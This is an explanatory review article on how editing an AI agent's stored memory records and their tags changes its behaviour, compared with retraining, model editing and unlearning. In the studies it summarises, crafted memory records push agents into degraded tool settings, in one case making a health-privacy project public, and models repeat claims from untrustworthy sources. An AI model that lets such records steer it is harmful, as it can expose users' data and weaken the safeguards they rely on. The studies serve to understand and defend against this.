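# Editing an AI system's stored memories and their metadata to change its attitudes, compared with retraining, model editing and unlearning

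## What does an AI system store, and what is a tagged record?

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, calculating what is likely to come next. An AI agent combines such a model with software that lets it search files, send messages or place orders. The model alone keeps nothing from one task to the next, so many developers give their agents a memory, a collection of notes about users, past events and lessons from earlier work. The agent reads and adds to these notes as it goes.

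Such notes supply facts and also influence what an agent does. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory and related subjects, points out that a stored preference can settle the details of an action without anyone noticing, and that an old summary can override fresh evidence because the software finds it more readily. Someone who wants an agent to treat a person, an option or a claim differently can edit these notes, or can change the model that reads them through fine-tuning, model editing or unlearning. Most of the differences between these approaches in reliability, traceability and side effects come from whether they change the notes or the model.

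### Weights, context and memory store

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model is in use. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "implicit memory" for the facts, common sense and associations that the weights hold from training. Nobody can look up a fact in the weights as they would in a file. Some of the studies the paper reviews trace facts to particular neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. Other studies point to the attention layers, which carry information between positions, or to circuits that run through both.

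The context is the text a model reads before it answers, including the instructions, the current request and any records the software has placed there. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) compares it to human working memory, which is just as short-lived. Ding and colleagues add that a passage in the context has no label of source or authority unless someone writes one in, and that models tend to underuse information in the middle of a long text.

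The memory store is a database or set of files outside the weights, from which an agent takes records into its context. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers a plain version. As Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains, each session starts with a fresh context by default, while an attached store appears to the agent as a folder of text files that outlasts the session. The agent reads and writes these files with its ordinary file tools. A store holds at most 2,000 of them. (Some research systems also train experience into small sets of added weights while the agent works, as Ding and colleagues describe, so the word "memory" does not always refer to an external store.)

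Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, put the relation between the three places into one formula:

$$y_t \sim f_\theta\big(\phi(o_t, s_t) \oplus \psi(M_t; q_t)\big)$$

Here $y_t$ is the agent's output at step $t$, $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $\phi(o_t, s_t)$ is what the agent currently observes and other information about its state. $M_t$ is the memory store, $q_t$ is a query, and $\psi$ is the retrieval step that picks records to fit the query. The sign $\oplus$ joins the two parts, usually by pasting the retrieved text into the context.

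Editing a record changes $M_t$ but not $\theta$, so it can affect an answer only through $\psi$, by changing which records reach the context or what they contain. Fine-tuning, model editing and unlearning change $\theta$, which is used in every answer whether or not the agent retrieves anything. The formula describes the system's design, but experiments are needed to measure how strongly a model responds to a retrieved record.

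### The parts of a record

A record is one entry in a memory store. It consists of content and tags, which are metadata such as a source, a date or a trust level.

For example, a manufacturer might use an AI purchasing agent to order components from two suppliers, A and B. The agent's store holds a record from March, "Order 118 from Supplier B arrived six days late", and one from May, "Order 131 from Supplier B arrived four days late". The agent has used these records to write a verdict, "Supplier B is unreliable", and a rule, "Use Supplier A for urgent orders". The verdict and the rule are derived records because the agent based them on other records. The full record of the verdict might look like this:

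| Part | What it holds | Value in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The statement itself | "Supplier B is unreliable" |
| Source | Who or what produced the record | The agent's own summary |
| Date | When the event happened, or when the agent wrote the record | 21 May |
| Confidence | How sure the writer was | 0.9 out of 1 |
| Importance | How much priority the record should have over others | High |
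| Scope | The users, tasks or period for which the record may serve | All purchasing |
| Trust level | How far the system should rely on the record's origin | Derived from trusted records |
| Parent records | The records on which it rests | The March and May records |

Source and parent records together give the provenance of a record, the account of where it came from and what it rests on.

Few systems keep all of this. Ding and colleagues model a record as a value plus seven other fields, including authority, scope and provenance, and note that most memory systems represent only the value explicitly. Some recent research designs store more. *MemLineage* (2026), a scheme for protecting agent memory, stores the writer, the time, a fingerprint of the original data, a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a list of parent records with a weight for each. A digital signature covers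 all these fields, so changing a tag invalidates the signature, just as changing the text would. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of memory in software agents, uses scores between zero and one for confidence, utility, risk and staleness. It can also withhold a derived record that lacks sufficient provenance.

Commercial stores can be much simpler. Redis' *Memory Editing*, which documents the database company's agent memory server, lists as editable fields the text, topics, named entities, record type, event date, user and namespace (a label that groups records). The system manages the identifier and most timestamps itself. The documentation shows no field for confidence, trust or parent records, so a developer would have to add these or write them into the text.

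A source tag also can't establish whether a record is true or still applies. *TRACE* (2026), a method for governing memory shared by several agents, separates where a statement came from from whether it still applies. For example, an authentic booking confirmation keeps its source after someone cancels the booking, though it no longer applies. Similarly, a source tag can show that the May record came from the warehouse log, but not whether Supplier B caused the delay.

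Trust levels have a related weakness. *MAP-Graph* (2026), another design for shared memory, calculates a record's trust value from all its recorded ancestors. It describes the calculation as a fixed rule over metadata and does not claim that it measures factual correctness. The verdict on Supplier B would score well under such a rule because its parent records are accurate, even though two deliveries are little evidence for such a large conclusion. Ding and colleagues warn that a lesson from a single failed run can, in the same way, become a lasting rule that nobody has checked.

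For that reason, it helps to tag each record with the kind of statement it makes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing, recommends keeping raw observations, extracted facts, inferred memories and revised memories separate. *Eywa* (2026), a long-term memory system, separates its storage in a similar way. Raw evidence never changes, but the system can repair, supersede or reject the beliefs derived from it, and each belief links back to its evidence.

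### Four ways to edit a record

A record edit is any change to a memory store. Suppose the manufacturer's buyer learns that the May delay was the company's own fault, because its warehouse turned the lorry away. Four edits are possible, and each leaves the store in a different state.

Rewriting a record means changing its content in place. For example, the buyer could add to the May record that the warehouse refused the first delivery. In Redis' system, a rewrite replaces the text and recalculates the numerical representation that the search uses, but keeps the identifier and creation date.

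A re-tag changes a record's metadata but not its content. The buyer might lower the verdict's confidence from 0.9 to 0.3, or narrow its scope to orders before June. *DreamBench-SWE* has status and validity tags that can block retrieval of a record without erasing the evidence. Consumer products offer similar controls. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can mark a source as not relevant where the control is available. They can also ask ChatGPT not to mention something again, which reduces later references but leaves the original source in place.

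Superseding a record means writing a newer one to replace it while keeping the older one as history. For example, "Supplier B has caused one late delivery" could supersede "Supplier B is unreliable". Ding and colleagues highlight Engram, a system that resolves conflicts by marking the older fact invalid and never deleting it. Engram stores both the date a fact held and the date the system recorded it, so it can reconstruct what the store contained at an earlier time. In a store of plain files, a person can do much the same by hand by moving the old file to an archive folder and writing a new one.

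Deleting a record removes it from use but may not remove everything derived from it. For example, OpenAI notes that deleting a chat does not automatically delete a saved memory that ChatGPT created from it. Ding and colleagues hold the system responsible for extending a deletion to summaries and other derived copies, but find few systems that do this.

Software does not always distinguish these four operations. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* lists only three kinds of change, "created", "modified" and "deleted", along with who made each one. If a file contains both a statement and its confidence score, rewriting the statement and lowering the score both count as "modified".

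Researchers have also studied retrieving and writing stored information more than updating or forgetting it. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieval, 200 with writing, 127 with updating and 66 with forgetting.

### Attitudes and factual beliefs

An attitude is how favourably, cautiously or confidently a system treats something, judged by what it says and does. Researchers can measure it without deciding whether the system has feelings.

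A factual belief concerns a claim that is true or false. The purchasing agent has such a belief if it acts as though order 131 arrived four days late. Its attitude toward Supplier B shows in other behavior, such as passing over a cheaper quote from B, asking B for guarantees that it does not ask of A, or describing B warily to a manager. Two agents can agree on every delivery date and still treat B differently in all these ways.

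Ding and colleagues draw a related distinction between facts, which an agent uses as evidence in its reasoning, and preferences, which it follows as standing instructions. The rule about urgent orders works like a preference. An attitude is broader than a stored preference because it can show in an agent's behaviour even when no record contains it.

The agent's wariness can come from the content of a record, such as the verdict, or from its tags, because a verdict with a confidence of 0.9 and a scope of all purchasing may count in decisions where a tentative note would not. It can also come from a disposition that training put into the weights, such as a habit of counting one bad report more heavily than several good ones. Editing a record changes the content and the tags but not the disposition, which the agent will still apply to the corrected records.

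To tell these apart, an operator could run the agent on the same orders with an empty store and see whether the wariness disappears. Any wariness that remains must come from the weights or from something else in the context, perhaps a standing instruction from the company. But this test would miss a habit of overweighting bad reports, because the agent would have none to read. To check for that habit, the operator could store records of the same two late deliveries for Supplier A. If the agent becomes equally harsh towards A, the problem is in how it reads such records and has little to do with B.

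### Fine-tuning, model editing and unlearning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, which changes its weights. The developer chooses the examples, and the training procedure determines how much each weight changes.

Model editing changes a model's weights by a direct calculation aimed at one association or behaviour. For example, an editor might change the city a model gives as a company's headquarters and try to leave its other answers unchanged.

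Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on a set of examples chosen by the developer, such as a person's private messages.

*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares external stores with memory inside the model, which includes edited weights. External stores allow explicit additions, revisions and deletions, and best support provenance and deletion logs. Changes inside the model are harder to localise and offer the least support for audits. The paper classifies designs but does not test them head-to-head. Its comparison also concerns upkeep, and an operator could document an edit perfectly without changing how the agent behaves.

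### What each method would change for Supplier B

Fairness to Supplier B can simply mean that the agent holds B responsible only for delays B caused and judges B by the same standard it applies to A.

With record edits, the buyer would add the cause to the May record and supersede the verdict. The buyer would also need to review the rule "Use Supplier A for urgent orders", which puts B at a disadvantage but may not turn up in a search for "Supplier B" because it doesn't name B. Rewriting both delivery records to say the goods came on time would also make the agent more favorable to B, but the records would then be false, because the deliveries were late.

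Fine-tuning would train the agent on purchasing cases in which the right decision depends on how many delays a supplier had and who caused them. This might improve how the agent treats every supplier, but the verdict would remain in the store, and the agent could still read it before the next order.

Model editing would change an association in the weights between Supplier B and unreliability. If an agent's only information about B is in its records, its weights contain no such association to correct. Editing could at most add a favourable association, which would conflict with an unfavourable record in the context.

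Unlearning has the same difficulty, because it removes the influence of training data, and the two deliveries in the example were never part of any training. But if the manufacturer had earlier fine-tuned the model on years of correspondence full of complaints about Supplier B, the agent could still be wary of B after the buyer corrected every record in the store.

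## How does editing a record or its tags change what an agent does?

Editing a record changes what an agent does only if it changes the text that reaches the agent's context. Several steps, most of them ordinary software, lie between the memory store and that text, and the edit can be lost at any of them.

### The path of one record

In May, after two late deliveries, the agent wrote the verdict "Supplier B is unreliable". The memory software saved the sentence with its tags and calculated its embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Months later, the buyer asks the agent to order more components. The software turns the request into a query, compares the query's embedding with the stored ones, and picks the few records that score best. It adds these to the model's context alongside the request, and the model generates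 its answer, perhaps an order to Supplier A.

A rewrite has to replace a record's embedding as well as its text, as it does in Redis' system and in *Uni-Mem* (2026), which trains a model to manage a memory store. Otherwise, searches would still match the record by its old text.

The search command in *Uni-Mem* returns only identifiers and text. An agent with such an interface would see a confidence score only if someone had written it into the text.

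A tag can act in two ways. Ordinary code can use it to select which records enter the model's context. The code applies the same rule every time, so an operator can work out the effect of an edit in advance. The software can also print the tag beside the record, for example as "confidence: 0.3". The model then processes the tag as text, and only testing can show whether it affects the output.

### Tags that code reads

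The simplest rules are filters. A filter might exclude all records with the lowest trust level, all expired records, or all records whose scope doesn't cover the current task. If the buyer narrows the verdict's scope to orders before June, a scope filter will exclude it from every later purchase, regardless of how the model would have interpreted it.

Ranking is less absolute. *Generative Agents* (2023), an early study of software characters that simulate human behaviour, gave each record a score:

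$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{recency}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{importance}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{relevance}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Recency decays exponentially with time. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that a language model assigns, and relevance is the similarity between the record's embedding and the query's. The software rescales each score to between 0 and 1, then adds them using the weights $\alpha$. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), the released code sets all three weights to 1, and most retrieval-based memories still use the scheme.

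Suppose Supplier B's next five orders arrive on time, the agent records this, and the context has room for only one record about B. Suppose also that other records in the store set the minimum and maximum of each scale. The figures below are invented.

| Record | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Supplier B is unreliable" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| "B's last five orders were on time" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
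| "Supplier B is unreliable", with importance cut to 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The edit leaves the text of both records unchanged, but the agent now reads the record of the five punctual orders instead of the verdict.

Lowering the verdict's importance only to 0.7 would have changed nothing, because the verdict would score 2.1 and still be selected. It loses its place only when its importance falls below 0.6. The edit would also matter much less if the context had room for two records, because the model would read both either way.

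Editing a record can itself change its ranking. Redis counts an edit as an access, and notes that this can raise the record's position in searches weighted by recency. If the manufacturer's store worked the same way, cutting the verdict's importance might also raise its recency score from 0.6 to 1.0. Its total score would then be 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, tied with the record it was supposed to rank below.

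The same edit can have a different effect in systems that use other formulas. *MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that multiplies similarity by a factor based on importance instead of adding the two. If we ignore some smaller terms, a record's score is its similarity to the query × (1 + its importance), so cutting importance from 0.9 to 0.2 lowers the multiplier from 1.9 to 1.2. Recency has a weight of zero in the tested configuration, so changing a record's date would not change its score, although the system does keep its active records in chronological order.

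After an answer, MEMOIR also automatically raises the importance of retrieved records whose words appear in that answer. This step never lowers importance. Anand and colleagues chose this design because letting importance decay pushed out old records needed for later questions. But MEMOIR could gradually undo a manual reduction in a record's importance if the search keeps finding the record and the model keeps repeating its words.

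Someone has to choose the kind of edit before any of these formulas matter. *Text2Mem* (2025) gives the example of a user who would rather not bring up lunch for now. This could be a request to delete the records about lunch, hide them for a time, or rank them lower. Some existing systems suppress the records briefly, others delete them, and many ignore the request. *Text2Mem* proposes translating such requests into commands with required fields before any code runs. The buyer's instruction "don't hold May against Supplier B" would need translating in the same way, because it could mean a filter, a lower importance score or a deletion.

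### How current systems retire old records

A person changed the tag in the worked example, but in most current systems software makes such changes all the time as new information arrives. A language model usually chooses the operation.

*Mem0* (2025) presents a widely used memory design for conversational agents. *EvoMemBench* (2026) lists the design's operations as add, update, delete and no change. If the store holds "B delivers in ten days" and the agent learns that B now delivers in six, an update overwrites the old figure. The model then can't confuse the two figures, but the old one can't be restored if the update was a mistake.

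Overwriting also depends on the software detecting that a new fact replaces an old one. Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, tested several designs on streams of 455 to 18,332 invented facts, in which later facts replaced earlier ones without being marked as replacements. When asked about replaced facts, Mem0 gave the outdated value 43.8% of the time on the shortest stream and 59.2% on the longest. Qin and Lu report that it overwrote the old value in only 8.6% of such cases. The test conditions were unfavourable to Mem0, which is meant for conversations and here ran on a small model, Qwen3-4B.

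Zep, another memory system, keeps old facts and records the period during which each fact held. A new fact ends the period of the one it replaces, and Zep uses the timestamps to resolve conflicts between facts. In the same test, Zep gave outdated values less often than Mem0, between 10% and 19% of the time, but it answered only 12% to 32% of the single-step questions correctly. When Qin and Lu used a larger model to extract the facts, Zep's accuracy rose to 77% and 86% on the two streams they repeated. The larger model was better at turning text into dated facts, while the rule for reading the dates stayed the same.

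MEMOIR has an optional step called SUPERSEDE for facts that go out of date. It looks for pairs of records with very similar embeddings (a cosine similarity of at least 0.85) and a sign of conflict, such as a negation. A language model then judges each pair under three prompts, one of which tells it to argue for keeping the older record. If at least two verdicts favour replacement, the software marks the older record inactive. That record stays in the archive with a link to its replacement, so an operator can restore it.

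In a preliminary test on ten long conversations, this step retired 24 records and prevented 68 of 82 retrievals of stale information. The search still found almost the same share of the relevant evidence. However, 24 retirements is a small sample, and Anand and colleagues say a full evaluation is still to come.

SUPERSEDE might well miss the case of Supplier B, because the judges must leave both records active if both can be true, and a generally unreliable supplier can still deliver five orders on time. A contradiction between two delivery times is much easier to detect than one between a general verdict and the evidence against it. The replacement also inherits up to half of the old record's importance, because the topic has proved useful even though the fact has changed. If the verdict had an importance of 0.9, its replacement would start with at least 0.45.

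Qin and Lu's own design keeps every value a fact has had, along with each value's status and links to the evidence. In the earlier example of B's delivery time, when the agent learns of the six-day figure, an operation called ACCEPT makes it active and marks the ten-day figure as superseded. If B later withdraws the new figure, REVOKE follows the link back and restores the ten-day figure. REJECT marks a value as having been wrong all along rather than out of date. If two managers report different delivery times and nothing indicates who is right, CONTEST keeps both and flags the conflict until RESOLVE settles it.

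The links matter because a system can keep an old value and still fail to restore it. In 140 trials, Qin and Lu stored a value, replaced it with a wrong one, and then told the system that the replacement was wrong without repeating the original. Their design restored the original every time. Zep still held the original but never restored it, because it has no operation for reopening a closed period.

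Mem0 overwrites old values. In the other designs, code uses a date or a status to keep retired values separate from current ones. In Qin and Lu's ledger, the model normally receives a single line with the current value, so it doesn't have to interpret the status.

### Tags that the model reads

Some designs deliberately show the model more. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem of an agent that meets a few timeouts, stores "API X failed", and then avoids the service, so it never finds out that the fault was temporary. The verdict on Supplier B could last for the same reason, since an agent that stops ordering from B collects no new evidence about it.

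Their system, BeliefMem, stores rival conclusions about the same matter, each with a probability. For Supplier B these might be "B is unreliable" and "B had a temporary transport problem". When new evidence supports a conclusion $h$, its probability rises by a rule known as noisy-OR:

$$p_{\text{new}}(h) = \min\big(1 - (1 - p_{\text{old}}(h))(1 - \Delta),\ 0.99\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is a language model's estimate of the strength of the new evidence, from 0 to 1. For example, supporting evidence of strength 0.6 raises a conclusion from 0.7 to 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88. If the new evidence supports a rival instead, the conclusion drops to 0.25, however high it was before. The probabilities of rival conclusions need not add up to one. Liao and colleagues describe them as uncalibrated confidence scores, so a score of 0.88 doesn't mean that such conclusions are right 88% of the time.

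BeliefMem's retrieval formula uses similarity and the time since the last update, but not the probability, so the probability has an effect mainly when the model reads it. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, an agent with BeliefMem completed 59.9% of the tasks using half of the available memories, against 54.0% for the best rival system and 39.8% for Mem0. Without the step that shows the model the uncertainty, the success rate fell to 51.8%. That suggests the model makes some use of this information, though the benefit might come mostly from the reminder that there is another explanation, with the numbers having little effect.

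The evidence on source labels is less encouraging. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined whether models ignore untrustworthy sources when told to. They generated documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and unattributed conspiracy texts. Each document had a web address or other label showing its supposed source.

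In one task, a single untrustworthy document contained the answer to a factual question, and the other 15 documents were irrelevant. The correct response was to say "I don't know". OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 repeated the untrustworthy answer more than 99% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best but still repeated it in 37% of cases when the source was the forum 4chan and 71% when it was fan fiction.

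The models did far better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. When Britannica contradicted an unattributed text, o3 failed to give Britannica's answer in 1.8% of cases, GPT-4o in 11.2%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in 32.5%. But when the models summarized the same kind of pair, with each document contributing a different fact, the unreliable text influenced 42.2% of o3's summaries and 8.0% of Gemini's.

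The models could identify the better sources when asked. In one case, Gemini's reasoning stated that fan fiction is not a factual source, but its output still included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that models often fail to act on their own judgements of source quality.

The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The test also can't isolate the effect of a label, because each document had both the address and the style of its source. If the buyer re-tags a record as untrustworthy, its wording stays sober, so the tag is the model's only sign that the record shouldn't be trusted.

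For record edits, the difference in results between the tasks is probably more useful than any single figure. Marking the verdict "low trust" has a good chance of working if the context also holds a better record that contradicts it. If the verdict is the only record about Supplier B in the context, the label may have almost no effect, and filtering the record out would be safer.

### Old facts beside their corrections

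A record can be outdated even when it comes from an excellent source. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a search returns both an old fact and its correction. It used a list of 455 statements numbered from oldest to newest. For 74 questions, the list held both an old answer and the newer one that replaced it.

The researchers gave the model four statements for each question. In one condition, these were the current fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, the old fact took the place of one unrelated statement, and everything else stayed the same. In the instructions, the researchers explained that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones.

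Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered all 74 questions correctly without the old fact but only 33 (44.6%) with it. The newer and larger Qwen3-14B fell from 100% to 87.8%. With the old fact, the two models gave 50 wrong answers in total, and all of them were the obsolete value.

When the researchers let the search fill 512 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) instead of 64, the smaller model's accuracy over all 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, even though the current fact was in the context every time. An operator who retrieves more records to reduce the influence of a bad one could therefore increase it instead, at least with a model like this one.

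Part of the effect may come from the models' weights. Many of the old statements matched common knowledge, and the corrections contradicted it. In one example, the list first gives Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and then "corrects" this to Thomas Kyd. Poikarayil and colleagues point out that their experiment can't separate the effect of an obsolete statement from the effect of what the model learned in training. A model has no prior knowledge of a small supplier's delivery times, so correcting a record of them might work better.

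Results also vary widely between models. In Qin and Lu's test on the same collection of facts, Qwen3-4B gave the outdated value for 37.5% of replaced facts. When each fact carried a printed tag numbering its order of arrival, the figure fell to 6.3%. The two studies used different prompts and retrieved different amounts of text, so the model may not be the only reason their results differ.

### The same tag, read by code or by the model

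Qin and Lu also directly compared having code or the model interpret the same information. In a simulated household, an object moved one, two, four or eight times, and reports about four other objects were mixed in. The model had to give the object's current location. In one version, code used the order of arrival to update the location with each report, and the model saw only the result. In another, the model saw the ten reports most similar to the question, each numbered by order of arrival. A third version left the numbers out. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over 140 trials for each number of moves.

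| Moves | Code applies the order | Model reads numbered reports | Model reads unnumbered reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 97.9 | 72.9 |
| 4 | 100 | 80.0 | 42.9 |
| 8 | 100 | 64.3 | 25.0 |

Printing the tag helped considerably, but less reliably with each further move. The search almost always returned the reports that mattered, but the model had difficulty sorting them by their numbers. When the researchers gave it the object's own reports already sorted, it was right in 94.3% of cases even after eight moves. This suggests that stores that have to show the model several versions of a fact could improve accuracy by sorting them in code before printing them, which is easy to do.

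The advantage of code depends on getting the right information into the store. Real conversations are longer and less explicit than the household reports. On 78 questions about facts that had changed during long chats, 69.2% of answers were correct when based on retrieved passages of the conversation, compared with 52.6% when based on values the software had settled in advance. The small model that extracted the facts missed updates that people mentioned only in passing and often filed the same fact under two different names, so the code applied its rule correctly but to incomplete records.

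Filtering by status tag can also remove information the agent needs. Using the ledger to remove superseded passages from the retrieved text cut outdated answers on those 78 questions from 23.6% to 10.9%, but also lost a few correct ones. Over the full set of 500 questions, the same filter lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 45.6%. Much of the drop came from questions such as how many films a user had watched, because the software treated each new film as an update to the last one and removed the earlier mentions. Similarly, if each delivery record for Supplier B superseded the one before, a purchasing agent would know how the latest order went but couldn't count how many were late.

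## Do stored records change an agent's attitudes, or only its facts?

A test can mark an agent's answer about a fact, such as a delivery time, right or wrong. Attitudes are harder to test because no single answer reveals them. Researchers have to give the same model different records and see whether it becomes more careless, more favourable or readier to agree. Such experiments show that records can change an agent's choices even in matters the records don't mention. They provide much less evidence about how often this happens in ordinary use or how long it lasts.

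### Preferences that leak into unrelated work

The clearest evidence comes from Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. They studied tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to operate other software. Each command has settings, and people rarely check them all. In one scenario, an agent merging a large product catalogue into a live system must choose between a quick and a comprehensive check of the data. One of its records describes the user's habit of skimming novels. The habit is irrelevant to the catalogue, but an agent that has read the record may choose the quick check.

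The researchers' test, MEMDRIFT, contains 105 such scenarios from seven fields, including healthcare, finance and law. The records in each scenario reflect one of five personal traits: impatience, thrift, a taste for simplicity, a relaxed view of risk, or self-reliance. The researchers ran each model without these records, with five or six neutral records about everyday life, and with five or six records reflecting the trait. They then calculated how many of the critical settings had become worse than in the run without records:

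$$r_c = \frac{|D_c|}{|P^*|}, \qquad \Delta = r_b - r_n$$

Here $P^*$ is the set of critical settings and $D_c$ is the subset that changed to a worse value under condition $c$, either neutral ($n$) or biased ($b$). If a command has four critical settings, and the biased records worsen two of them while the neutral records worsen none, then $\Delta$ is 0.5. Subtracting the neutral rate accounts for the small disturbance that any extra text might cause in a model.

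All eight models chose degraded settings more often with the biased records, at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral records. None of the records contained instructions on how the agent should do its work. In the same way, a record that the manufacturer's buyer always books the cheapest flight could make a purchasing agent choose the cheapest supplier for a safety-critical part.

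These rates come from worst cases that the researchers designed. A language model wrote the scenarios and records, tested them on GPT-5.2, and revised them over up to four attempts to make the effect as large as possible. The results show how far records can shift an agent's choices, but Dabas and colleagues do not estimate how often real users' records do so.

The model that wrote the records had seen the commands, so the records could also share words with the settings, such as "quick". To remove this overlap, the researchers swapped records between scenarios that involved the same trait but shared no such words. The excess degradation $\Delta$ fell from 0.742 to 0.632 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.430 to 0.177 for GPT-5.4. So more than half of GPT-5.4's drift depended on a close match between records and task, but both models still did clearly worse than with neutral records.

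When the researchers varied the share of biased records, even a small share could produce almost the full effect, so deleting most of the biased records may achieve little. The drift also persisted when a simulated user mentioned the preferences in conversation and one of three memory systems, including Mem0, decided what to save. These systems often dropped the personal context and stored the preference as a general rule. "Skims novels on holiday" might then reach the model as "prefers speed", with no sign that it concerns novels. A scope tag could have preserved that information.

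Some settings in real software are vulnerable to the same problem. Dabas and colleagues scanned the descriptions of 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 608 as susceptible. They then tested isolated copies of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, again with records refined for maximum effect, and caused drift in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one case, the agent made a code project public instead of private, even though the project was subject to health-privacy rules.

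### Why warnings and filters only partly help

Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant records reduced their effect but did not eliminate it. When Dabas and colleagues instructed the model to classify each record by relevance and disregard the irrelevant ones, its rate of degraded settings fell from 0.50 to 0.33, still above the rate of 0.07 with neutral records.

An experiment on Llama 3.3 70B suggests why the instruction did not do more. The researchers measured the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, just before it chose a critical setting. To find a direction for haste, for example, they took the difference between the activations when the instructions explicitly told the model to be hasty and when they told it to be the opposite. Records about an impatient user contained no instructions but moved the activations in the same direction. When the researchers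 moved the activations the other way, the correct setting returned in 49 of 66 drifted calls.

So at least in this model, a story about the user's habits has some of the same internal effect as an order. A warning in the instructions would then have to counteract an existing influence, which could explain why it only weakens the drift. Shared words explain a smaller part of the excess degradation, since replacing them with synonyms reduced it from 0.331 to 0.237.

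A filter works earlier, by removing irrelevant records before the main model reads them. Dabas and colleagues tried one that used a small model, Qwen3-8B, and it removed every biased record in MEMDRIFT. But MEMDRIFT keeps private life and professional work far apart by design, which makes irrelevant records easy to identify. The researchers therefore built 50 harder cases from *PersistBench* (2026), a test of when assistants should disregard stored records. In these cases, the filter kept only 61.0% of the relevant records and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. For example, a record that the user follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer is relevant to a meal plan because it implies that the user is a vegetarian, but a filter that checks only for obvious connections will discard it.

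*PersistBench* calls the underlying problem cross-domain leakage, meaning that a record from one area of life influences an answer in another, where it is irrelevant. The test also includes records that should influence the answer, so a model can't score well by ignoring its memory.

A gentler approach is to change the layout of the records without editing them. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, grouped records by domain instead of giving the model one long list. Their best layout reduced leakage by an average of 8.8% across seven models. This takes almost no effort, but most of the leakage remains. For a record that concerns only the user's leisure, a scope filter should be more dependable.

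### Opinions that move as text accumulates

The preferences in MEMDRIFT belong to the user. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested whether a model's own stated opinions change. They let text build up in the context rather than using a memory store. They asked a model a question, gave it something to discuss or read, and asked the question again.

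In the debates, two models took opposite sides on a moral dilemma or on whether to answer a possibly unsafe request. In the reading task, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures and then answered questions on subjects such as gun control. The researchers also measured actions by giving the models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position, much as choosing a vegan restaurant implies some support for veganism. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the position changed.

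| Model | Stated view, after debate | Action, after debate | Stated view, after reading | Action, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |

The debates and the reading used different questions, so the table can't show that debate is inherently more powerful. The table also omits the largest figure for reading, which came from Grok 4, a model that did not take part in the debates. After reading, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated views and 23.3% of its actions. When one model tried to persuade another by supplying relevant facts, GPT-5's stated views changed in 72.7% of cases. Some of the smallest changes, such as GPT-5's 1.7% after its own web research, could be ordinary variation between answers.

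Actions also changed, but at different rates and times from stated views. GPT-5 changed its stated views more often than its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often after debates. In longer attempts at persuasion, stated views mostly shifted in the early rounds, and actions continued to shift later. An operator who wants to know an agent's attitude to Supplier B should therefore check its orders as well as ask it.

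Geng and colleagues also tried to find out which sentences caused the changes. They hid the sentences most closely related to each question, using a small selection of texts and questions, and found no consistent effect. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its view in 86.7% of cases when ten sentences were hidden and in 90.0% when 200 were hidden. The researchers conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its specific statements about the subject. If the same is true of records, deleting every record that names Supplier B could leave an agent wary of it. But the finding may not apply to records, because an agent usually reads a handful of short ones, which have far less general framing than a book.

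The researchers measured the changes immediately after each task, so the results don't show whether a model would keep its new position through later, unrelated work.

### Keeping track of the user's attitudes

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tests how well a model tracks a user's changing beliefs, not whether the model's own beliefs change. It uses 2,400 simulated histories, each with 10 to 50 conversations about health, politics, personal values or products. Human annotators scored the user's position after each conversation on scales from −1 to 1. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then estimated these scores, either from the current conversation alone or with five earlier ones retrieved from the history.

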